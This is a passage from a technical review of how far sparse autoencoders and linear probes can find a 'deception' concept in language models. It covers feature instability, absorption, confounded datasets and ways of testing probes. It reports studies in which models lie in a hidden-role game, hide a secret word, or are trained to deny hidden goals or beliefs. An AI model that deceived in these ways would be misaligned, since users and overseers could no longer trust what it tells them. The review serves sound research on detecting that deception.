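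To measure stability, Nelson and colleagues trained several copies of each SAE with different random seeds. They paired the atoms of two copies one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity. Code overlap is the number of paired atoms that are active in both copies, divided by the number active in at least one. The table compares synthetic data, generated from 4,096 random directions, with activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Each row after the first adds one change to the SAE in the row above.

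| SAE | Synthetic: dictionary similarity | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Entries may be negative | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Training favours approximate RIP | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Encoder refines the code in five steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

For the standard model on Pythia, an overlap of 0.40 means that two copies share roughly 23 of their 40 active atoms. The dictionary similarity of 0.81 makes them look much more alike. The final model was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data, but on Pythia it was less stable than the standard model despite having the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect the remaining problem is optimisation. Real activations may also violate the theorem's assumptions, and these results can't separate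 the two explanations.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Larger SAEs can also learn different features when only the random seed changes and the data and their order stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other run.

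Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. For instance, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. That a feature is easy to interpret is therefore poor evidence that it would reappear after retraining.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency*. They measured the average similarity of paired atoms, which reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is compatible with the lower figures, because an average of 0.80 could come from 60% of atoms matching perfectly and 40% matching at 0.5. Paulo and Belrose found two such clusters, one of high similarity and one of low. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that researchers should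 report consistency routinely, and they show that it tracks recovery of the true features on synthetic data. Features learned from real text can still be blends even when they are consistent.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to study the features that fail to reappear across runs (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). On average, a feature from one run had a close match in another about 75% of the time. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones responded more often to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

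As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often find the same region but learn different directions within it. This resembles block identifiability. If deception and violation shared such a region, each run could mix the two differently. The region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation space, so knowing it doesn't narrow the search for deception much.

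### Absorption

When concepts are correlated, sparsity itself can produce the wrong features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when one concept occurs only if another does. An SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" activated instead, and its atom contained some of the direction for starting with S. When the researchers removed that part of the atom, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling of the word.

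The cause is easy to reproduce in a toy model with four perpendicular features and an SAE of the same size. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE merged the more general feature's direction into the atom for the more specific one, so the general feature's atom stopped firing whenever the specific feature occurred.

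Suppose every prompt forbids lying, so every lie is also a violation. Suppose also that 20% of texts contain a violation, and half of those texts contain a lie. With the correct atoms, a lie activates both the deception and violation features, and a text activates 0.3 features on average. If the deception atom becomes (1, 2) and the violation feature stops activating on lies, the average falls to 0.2 with no loss in reconstruction. The deception feature still detects every lie, but steering with its atom also adds violation, and the violation feature misses half of all violations.

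If an SAE has specific features for lies about identity or money, its general deception feature might not activate on those lies. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on SAE features to track deceptive behaviour because of this problem, called absorption. They found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

Spare atoms can cause a similar problem even without a strict hierarchy. In the original 90% example, half the texts are deceptive, and an SAE with one atom per concept activates an average of one feature per text. If the SAE also has the atom (1, 2) for the combination, it can use that atom alone for the 45% of texts with both concepts, which lowers the average to 0.55. The deception feature then fires only on obedient lies, which are 10% of all lies.

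### Hedging

Making the SAE narrower is not a solution. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts together, because representing two concepts imperfectly can give a lower squared reconstruction error than representing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

The first experiment used an SAE with one feature for two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the feature represented the more common one correctly. When the second concept could occur only alongside the first, and did so 20% of the time, the feature included some of the second concept. When the two were negatively correlated, it included the second concept with a negative sign. A stronger sparsity penalty could prevent the mixing when the correlation was positive but weak, but not when the second concept occurred only with the first or when the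 correlation was negative. An SAE with exactly one feature per concept recovered both despite the correlation, but nobody knows the right number of features for a language model.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the experimenters added 64 atoms to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old atom had contained part of a concept that now had its own atom, it should lose that part. The experimenters therefore measured how far the old atoms moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was worst in narrow SAEs, but it remained above zero even in the widest, which had 65,536 atoms.

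Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, in which successively larger groups of features must each reconstruct the activation, reduce absorption but increase hedging in the smallest groups. Adjusting the weight of each group improved most benchmark scores but did not eliminate either problem. A newer method, C²R, reduces absorption without worsening reconstruction by penalising features that point in similar directions and fire together. None of these methods adds information about which concepts can vary separately.

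### Stability and separation

If stability helped separate concepts, more stable SAEs should be better at removing a correlate from a probe. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard set of SAE benchmarks, measures this ability with a test called spurious correlation removal. The test takes a probe that relies on a correlate, sets the SAE features for the correlate to zero, and measures how much the probe improves.

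Nelson and colleagues ran this test on their four Pythia SAEs. The standard TopK model scored highest, at 0.381. The version with negative entries scored 0.330, although it was the most stable by both measures in the table. The version trained for approximate RIP scored 0.348, and the one with the five-step encoder, whose codes were the least stable, scored 0.293. Greater stability therefore did not bring better separation, but the scores don't show that it makes separation worse.

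The benchmark is also questionable. Setting a feature to zero clearly means "absent" only if the feature can't take negative values, so the benchmark may favour the standard model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked how much benchmark scores vary between repeated runs, whether they agree with the ground truth on synthetic data, and whether they distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. Spurious correlation removal failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin recommends against using it to evaluate SAEs.

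### Features with the label "deception"

The labels in SAE catalogues are usually written by a language model that reads examples of text on which each feature fires. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" respond when a model lies. They gave 38 models the transcript of a game in which the model secretly leads one team and can probably win only by denying it. All 38 lied at least once.

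DeLeeuw and colleagues examined GemmaScope features during these lies. Most features with labels about deception stayed inactive, and only one, labeled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and none of these changes stopped the lying. Similar changes to a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they ran only a few trials on some models. Either absorption or inaccurate labels could explain the inactive features.

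In a second experiment with 149 prompts about insider trading, average SAE activations did distinguish responses that carried out the trade from refusals. But the most informative features concerned quantity fields, market regulation and trading, so they may have tracked the subject matter.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports a more positive result. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input. In each of 100 prompts, the system message gave Qwen3-4B a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden, and the user then asked for it. Lim and colleagues called a response deceptive if it did not reveal the word. They traced the model's computation from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", and kept 112 features that could change the outcome.

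Suppressing the ten most frequent features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had hidden it. Amplifying them made the model hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal the word in half of the cases where it had hidden it. Suppressing only two of the ten, "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", had the same effect as suppressing all ten. Suppressing other pairs from the ten worked in 45.8% of cases on average.

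These features clearly affect whether the model keeps a secret, but it is doubtful that they represent deception. A model that declines to reveal a password has not necessarily tried to make anyone believe something false, and here it was following its instructions. In the Secret Agenda game, a rule prohibited lying, so every lie was a violation. Deception therefore went with following the rules in one study and breaking them in the other, but both studies involved secrecy, and the features that stood out in both were about secrecy.

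*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends testing whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, and specific to it. The transcoder study provides strong evidence of necessity within its own prompts and weak evidence of sufficiency. It did not test whether the features distinguish lying from keeping someone's secret. A readable label isn't enough to show that a feature passes these tests, because interpretability is only loosely related to control. Across 90 SAEs, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.298 between interpretability and steering performance.

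A feature labeled "deception" may represent talk about deception rather than deception itself. Passages about fraud, betrayal and lying politicians are common in ordinary text and share a distinctive vocabulary, so an SAE can reconstruct their activations efficiently with a feature for that vocabulary. The feature may reappear with every seed because the vocabulary is common, and a language model that labels it from its strongest examples will reasonably call it "deception". But a lie such as "I am a Snail", which one model produced in a version of the game, contains none of those words. The feature could stay inactive on that lie and still fire on an honest news report about a fraud trial.

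## Checking the conditions for deception

The theorems treat deception as a variable that has a value for every text. Before applying them, an experimenter has to decide what that variable is and how to determine its value in a given text. Both are harder for deception than for language or sentiment.

### Falsehood, lying and deception

A falsehood is a statement that doesn't match the world. A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) cites the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing a belief that is false and that the deceiver believes to be false. Because it is doubtful that AI systems have intentions, Berger also defines deception without them, as behaviour that causes or prolongs false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's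 goals.

A model with outdated training data can state a falsehood honestly. If a model believes it deleted a file and says it didn't, it has lied, even if the deletion failed. A speaker can also deceive without lying. In Bronston v. United States, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had had one for about six months. He didn't mention that he had also had personal accounts.

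Berger tested whether probes trained to separate true from false statements also catch this kind of deception. The test set had 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and one that was misleading but not false. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading answers and 23% of the honest ones. When Berger put the statements in a dialogue for both training and testing, the figures were 84%, 74% and 7%. The dialogue probe therefore responds to something besides falsity, but it may be detecting answers that avoid the question rather than deception. For example, one misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

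*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, defined as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A model capable of this might also undermine the tests meant to catch it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower target, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model believes to be false. Identifying a knowing falsehood doesn't require establishing intent, but it still requires knowing what the model believes.

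### Attributing beliefs to a model

One way to find a model's beliefs is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, did this with LLaMA 30B. After training on other topics, their probes classified scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy, but negated scientific statements with 37% to 41% accuracy. Adding the original scientific statements and some negations from another topic to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to 53% to 60%.

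Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more labels can't fully solve the problem. People can only label statements whose truth is clear to them, and among those, the true statements are nearly the same as the ones that are commonly believed or easy to verify. Logical consistency doesn't single out truth either. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but so should the probabilities of "this statement is true and commonly believed" and its negation.

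A probe can also be accurate without measuring a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what the uncle believes. A pattern of activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it and the pattern can be wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a system trained to predict tokens cannot have beliefs. They argue that keeping track of the truth may help it predict, and they consider whether it has beliefs an empirical question.

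Smith and colleagues use a practical criterion, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. Even so, they find three problems with existing labels for deception:

- **Reflexes.** A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a response to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything.
- **Role-play.** In one test, a secret agent who has covered up a security breach has to report to the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was secure, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if writing fiction.
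- **Changed beliefs.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to make it say otherwise. "I am Qwen" may then be a sincere mistake.

All three objections apply to a typical label. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Labeling replies this way assumes that the instruction doesn't change the model's belief, and it makes the instruction part of the definition of a lie.

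Von Klinski and colleagues define lying relative to what the default assistant believes, which they measure by sampling five answers when there is no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore lies when it says that the Earth is flat, even if the character is sincere. This definition settles the role-play problem and is reasonable for protecting users, who receive the same misinformation whether or not the character is sincere. But it changes what the detector has to detect, because a detector could succeed without responding to any attempt to mislead.

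Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: clear evidence in the conversation, such as a tool's output; the answer the model gives once the pressure to lie is removed; or training that the model could have done well on only by learning the fact. The first is the most secure, but a probe trained on this evidence could learn to detect contradictions within a text. To test this, they used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a nonlinear probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The text alone can't explain this result, though some other difference between the two models' weights might contribute.

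A model's actions can be better evidence of its beliefs than its answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to believe that its user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model used feminine forms for the speaker and attributed this choice to the user's gender in its written reasoning. The researchers built 13 models whose beliefs they verified through this kind of reasoning, after finding limited evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of models trained to deceive. They note that the approach is partly circular, because verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test set therefore excludes lies that no method can detect.

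A disagreement between a truth probe and the model's answer does not by itself show deception. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) found that most such disagreements occur when either the probe or the answer is uncertain.

### Lying as a mismatch

Even if we know what a model believes, there may be no direction for lying. Let b be 1 if the model believes it deleted a file and 0 if it believes it did not, and let a be 1 if it says that it did and 0 if it denies it. There are four combinations:

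| Belief b | Answer a | The answer is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Honest |
| 1 | 0 | A lie |
| 0 | 1 | A lie |
| 0 | 0 | Honest |

Suppose the activation contains only a direction for b and another for a. A linear probe then computes a weighted sum, w₁b + w₂a. The two lies score w₁ and w₂, while the honest answers score w₁ + w₂ and 0. Both pairs of scores add up to w₁ + w₂, so the lies can't both be above a threshold while the honest answers are both below it. If the four combinations are equally common, every choice of weights gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and no threshold classifies more than 75% of answers correctly.

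A linear direction for lying therefore exists only if the model also computes the mismatch, b + a − 2ab, which is 1 for lies and 0 for honest answers. It might combine the question and the answer into one statement, "I did not delete the file", and represent that statement as false. Negation requires a similar step, because "not" reverses the truth of the rest of the sentence. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested scored below chance on negated statements, as we would expect if they mostly detected the truth of the sentence without the "not".

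An incomplete dataset can hide the problem. If the model did delete the file in every example, every lie is a "no" and every honest answer is a "yes", so a probe for the word "no" separates them perfectly. Lying can also coincide with falsity. Von Klinski and colleagues keep only questions that the default assistant answers correctly, so all the lies in their data are false and all the honest answers are true. To separate lying from falsity, a dataset would also need honest mistakes and lies that happen to be true.

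Much of Hollinsworth and colleagues' training data includes all four combinations. They start with a truthful or deceptive answer, add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and supply "Yes" or "No" as the reply. Neither the reply alone nor the honesty of the first answer alone is enough to tell whether the reply is a lie. But the researchers chose the replies, so the model being probed may not have intended to deceive anyone.

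Some evidence suggests that models compute mismatches even between unrelated features. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses experiments in which linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could detect whether a statement had exactly one of two features, such as beginning with "Alice" and containing "not". One commenter who tried something similar on another model reached at most 75% accuracy, which a probe can achieve without any direction for the mismatch. Another suggested that models compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that a probe can pick up the difference. A probe might therefore find a direction for lying that the model never uses.

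These mismatches also make it risky to hold a correlate fixed. If no training text violates an instruction, deception has the same value as the mismatch between deception and violation, so a probe may learn a combination of the two. That probe would do worse once violations occur. Varying the correlate independently of deception is safer.

Another approach is to identify only the model's belief. A monitor could read the model's answer in the text and compare it with the output of a belief probe. The theorems would have to separate belief from correlates such as what most people believe, but the model would not need a direction for lying.

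### Which correlates can vary independently

The most important correlates of deception are falsity, low likelihood, disobedience, a persona's beliefs, harmful topics and incentives. An experimenter can vary some of these freely, but others are part of what deception means.

Likelihood, disobedience and topic are the easiest to vary. Von Klinski and colleagues made false answers more likely than true ones by showing the model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers. To reverse compliance, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared the correct "(13)" with the incorrect "[11]", which follows the formatting instruction. But training also teaches models to be honest, so a lie may violate that rule even when it follows every instruction in the prompt. Separating deception from harmful topics requires honest and deceptive answers to the same questions. In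 an early version of one benchmark, the model read that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, so the pressure to lie always came with a dangerous subject.

Falsity can vary independently of lying, as honest mistakes show, but being believed false is part of the definition of lying, so it can't. Whether a persona's beliefs are a correlate depends on whose beliefs count. They are a correlate under the definition by von Klinski and colleagues, who varied them using Nora, a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. If a lie is instead a statement that contradicts the persona's own belief, removing that belief from the representation would remove part of the concept.

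A reward is only a correlate of lying, because people can lie without one and a model can stay honest when offered one. Strategic deception, however, has to serve some goal, so an experimenter can vary the goal and the reward but can't remove every goal and still have examples of strategic deception.

### Which theorems apply

The table gives the condition most at risk of failing for each family of theorems. "Written lies" are lies that characters tell in texts the experimenter wrote or generated, not the model's own lies.

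| Family | Condition most at risk | Can an experimenter create it? | Can anyone test it? | What would be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variables | Contexts don't change the direction for deception | Often for written lies, rarely for the model's own | Partly, with matched and labelled texts | Each concept that varies enough, or blends if the condition fails |
| Concept-conditional data | The filter responds only to deception | Nearly, if the text settles what is true | Yes, by checking its errors for each correlate | Whatever the filter measures |
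| Interventions | The change affects only deception and overrides its causes | Yes for written lies, not reliably for the model's own | Partly, because beliefs are hard to check | Written deception, or a blend with its causes |
| Sparse pairs | Belief, answer and lying don't change in fixed proportions | Only if they are matters of degree | Yes, with labels for all three | Lying, or separate variables for different lies |
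| Sparse dictionaries | Deception often occurs without its correlates | Partly, by choosing the training text | Only with labels for the correlates | Recurring features, which may be blends |

**Auxiliary variables.** The context may change how the model represents deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that in Llama-3.1-70B the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Removing the general difference between the two settings increased the similarity, so correlates explain part of the gap. An experimenter can remove the original prompt before reading the activations for written lies, but when the model itself lies, the prompt may be what makes the statement deceptive.

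**Concept-conditional data.** These theorems suit facts stated in the conversation, for which Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong. They checked the labels against another language model's judgements, so the estimate misses any errors the two share. Spontaneous deception is harder to filter. Luikham's automated judge agreed with a person on 82% of omission ratings and sometimes penalised answers for leaving out details the user didn't need, so a filter based on it would partly select for completeness.

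Randomising written lies meets the condition on interventions, but using orders or rewards to get the model itself to lie doesn't reliably meet it. We can check whether a prompt made violations more common, but we can't easily check whether it changed the model's beliefs.

**Sparse pairs.** Lying can't change unless the belief or the answer changes too. With yes-or-no values, any two different rows of the table of beliefs and answers differ in exactly two of the three variables (belief, answer and lying). If all six pairs of rows are equally common, separate variables for an honest "yes", a false "yes" and a false "no" can represent the same data with an average of 1.5 changes. A sparse method would then split lying into two variables, and combining them would require labels.

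Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a dataset built to include more obedient lies, but an SAE with spare atoms might still learn a separate feature for each common combination of deception and its correlates. Detecting this would require labels for the correlates.

The best candidates are therefore concept-conditional data and interventions, applied to written lies about facts that the text makes clear. Neither is guaranteed to work for the model's own deception, and the evidence is mixed on whether a direction found in written lies carries over to it. The three detectors by Cooney and colleagues that did not read the model's reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The larger nonlinear probes by Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on hidden goals.

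### Whether deception is one concept

The table assumes there is a single variable to recover. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that different forms of deception need different probes. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a system prompt contained instructions to be honest or to deceive. Some prompts were general, and others described one of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or forgery.

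Across ten datasets, the standard general prompt gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe gave 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe using the same data they scored it on. In a fairer test on synthetic examples of each type, the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the top three probes for only 8.

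Many of these probes also seem to measure the same thing. The scores of six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a general intent to deceive. Some of the differences between probes may simply come from the wording of the prompts, since each probe learned to distinguish two prompts.

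Luikham's results suggest something in between. We would get a cosine of 0.5 if each direction were the sum of a shared part and a separate part, with all three parts equal in length and perpendicular to one another. A probe trained on spontaneous deception identified instructed deception with 98% balanced accuracy, so the two settings have something in common. But a classifier trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. These results come from one model, and the shared part could itself be a correlate of deception.

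If the types of deception are separate variables, "deception" refers to a block of variables. Recovering that block would separate deception from violation, but a single probe direction might still miss some types. Recovering each type separately requires more variation. The filtering theorem requires four datasets if deception and violation are the only concepts of interest, but 19 if the concepts are violation and 16 types of deception.

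The model may also have no variable for deception. Smith and colleagues compare this possibility to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may find each one by searching through moves, without any internal feature for discovered attacks. If a model's deception arose this way, a probe could succeed on familiar cases without finding anything that would carry over to new ones.

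An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by choosing one type, such as knowing falsehoods, and using questions to turn other types into it. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and checking whether the model believes its own answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this for agents that might be pursuing a hidden task. After each action, they ask "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supply the answers "No" and "Yes", and compare the probe's scores for the two. This turns an omission into a true or false statement, although the model did not choose to make it.

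## Building and testing a deception probe

People usually build a deception probe by training a classifier on labelled texts rather than by fitting one of the identifiable models. The theorems still help because they show how the texts have to vary. So the builder lists the correlates of deception, crosses them with deception in the dataset, trains the probe, and then tests it on data where each correlate's usual association with deception is reversed.

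### The instruction-pair method

Many current probes follow a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, the researcher supplies a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's reply to each of two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researcher then trains a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction came before the reply. The method leaves out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

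*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes on new examples of strategic deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that their probe caught 96% of deceptive replies in role-play scenarios, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. When the threshold was set from whole replies, the probe caught 73.2%.

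The label in this dataset records the instruction, and the model never chooses to lie. Anything else the instruction changes is therefore perfectly correlated with the label. In one of Jayabahu's control experiments, the supplied replies made no claim that could be true or false, yet probes still identified which instruction came before them, so a high score on this task doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

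The wording of the instructions also matters more than any other part of the method. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. With the default wording, a probe had an AUROC of only 0.374 on one set of lies from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697, although the researchers picked that wording after seeing the results.

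### Listing the correlates

The best place to look for correlates is the procedure that produced the data. If the deceptive and honest texts come from different prompts or models, or cover different topics, each difference is a possible correlate. One can then check how well each difference predicts the label without using any activations.

Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues (2026), shows why this check is worthwhile. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, in seven datasets. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although other tests show that they know them. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that 125 of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B in this dataset were denials of knowledge. Flagging every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916, so a probe with a similar score might have learned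 only to recognize denials.

Some correlates are harder to see in the text. Von Klinski and colleagues found that the honest reply had a higher likelihood than the role-played falsehood in 83% of pairs. Who wrote a reply can also matter, because a model may represent its own words differently from words someone else wrote for it, so Hollinsworth and colleagues added replies from other sources to the model-generated parts of their dataset. They also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for text length and the number of messages.

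Errors in the labels can introduce further correlates. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama 3.3 70B's answers in a second Liars' Bench dataset, where Llama chooses wrong answers to hazardous questions. The checker disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. If many of the supposed lies are answers to ambiguous questions, a probe can improve its score by detecting ambiguity.

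### Crossing the correlates with deception

A dataset that crosses deception with violation needs all four combinations of the two, including the obedient lies and disobedient truths from the two-feature example. There are 16 combinations of deception and three yes-or-no correlates, and 2,048 combinations of deception and ten.

It is tempting to save work by making each correlate equally common in both classes, without collecting every combination. For example, take deception (d), violation (v) and low likelihood (l), and collect only these four kinds of text:

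| d | v | l |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Violation and low likelihood each occur in half of the honest texts and half of the deceptive ones, so neither alone predicts deception. But a text is deceptive exactly when it has one of these features and not the other. If the model computes that mismatch, a probe for it will separate the training data perfectly. Collecting texts with all eight combinations of deception, violation and low likelihood prevents this.

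Jayabahu tested the effect of crossing in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. A probe trained to read the bit on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials.

On ally trials, the secret bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe for either one has identical training data. On rival trials they are opposites, so the AUROCs for the two must add up to 1, and a score of 0.006 for the bit means 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both ally and rival trials, its AUROC for the bit was 1.000. This probe had about twice as many training examples, but the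 result shows that the bit could still be decoded, though it may only have been a copy of the number in the prompt.

Held-out data with the same correlation as the training data can't show whether a probe detects deception or its correlate. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified every held-out ally trial correctly under the same prompt. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

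Another form of crossing holds a correlate fixed while deception varies. Al Zami and colleagues held the wording of denials fixed. They wrote 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They followed every question with the same denial of knowledge, which was false for the first 60 and true for the others. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave them a direction for knowing the answer.

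They tested this direction on real replies with identical wording, some lies and some honest. It separated the lies from the honest replies on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. However, the content of the questions still correlated with whether the reply was a lie. A text classifier could tell with 95% accuracy which of the 120 questions had answers, and matching the questions more closely reduced its accuracy only to 86%.

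### Training

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* takes two easy precautions in training. It splits its data so that no statement appears in both the training and the test set, because a probe could otherwise memorise individual facts. It also keeps the system prompt out of the probe's input, though this helps less when the prompt has already influenced the reply's activations.

The choice of layer can reverse a result. On the denials of hazardous knowledge, the standard Liars' Bench probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 at layer 20. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well. Researchers should therefore choose the layer without looking at the test data.

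Von Klinski and colleagues designed a probe to ignore compliance and likelihood. It is a logistic regression on the token that ends the model's reply, and it learns from three kinds of examples in equal proportions:

- **True and false statements.** The user asks for a fact, and the reply gives a true or false one, such as the country a city is in.
- **Negated statements.** These are the same, but with "not", so the probe can't treat negation as a sign of falsehood.
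- **Instruction-conflicting answers.** The system prompt demands the wrong answer. For instance, it says always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is then true but disobedient, and "No" is false but obedient.

In the instruction-conflicting examples, the models assigned the false answer more than 99% of the probability, so it is the likely answer as well as the compliant one. In the other two thirds of the data, truth and compliance still go together, because a false reply to a request for a fact disobeys the request. The full dataset is therefore unbalanced, and a difference of means would still lean towards compliance. Logistic regression can do better because, with the conflicting examples included, truth is the only one of these properties that separates all the data.

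### Testing with the correlates reversed

To test this probe and earlier ones, von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset of 8,916 replies from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. A language model and then one of the researchers checked that the assistant's answer was true and the persona's false.

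In these data, the system prompt alone is enough to tell which answer is false. The experimenters therefore built a second version, called the shared-persona test, in which both answers come after the persona's prompt. The true answer is now out of character, less likely and contrary to the instructions. Three more tests each reverse one suspected correlate: likelihood, the persona's private belief, or compliance with a formatting instruction.

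The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive examples.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
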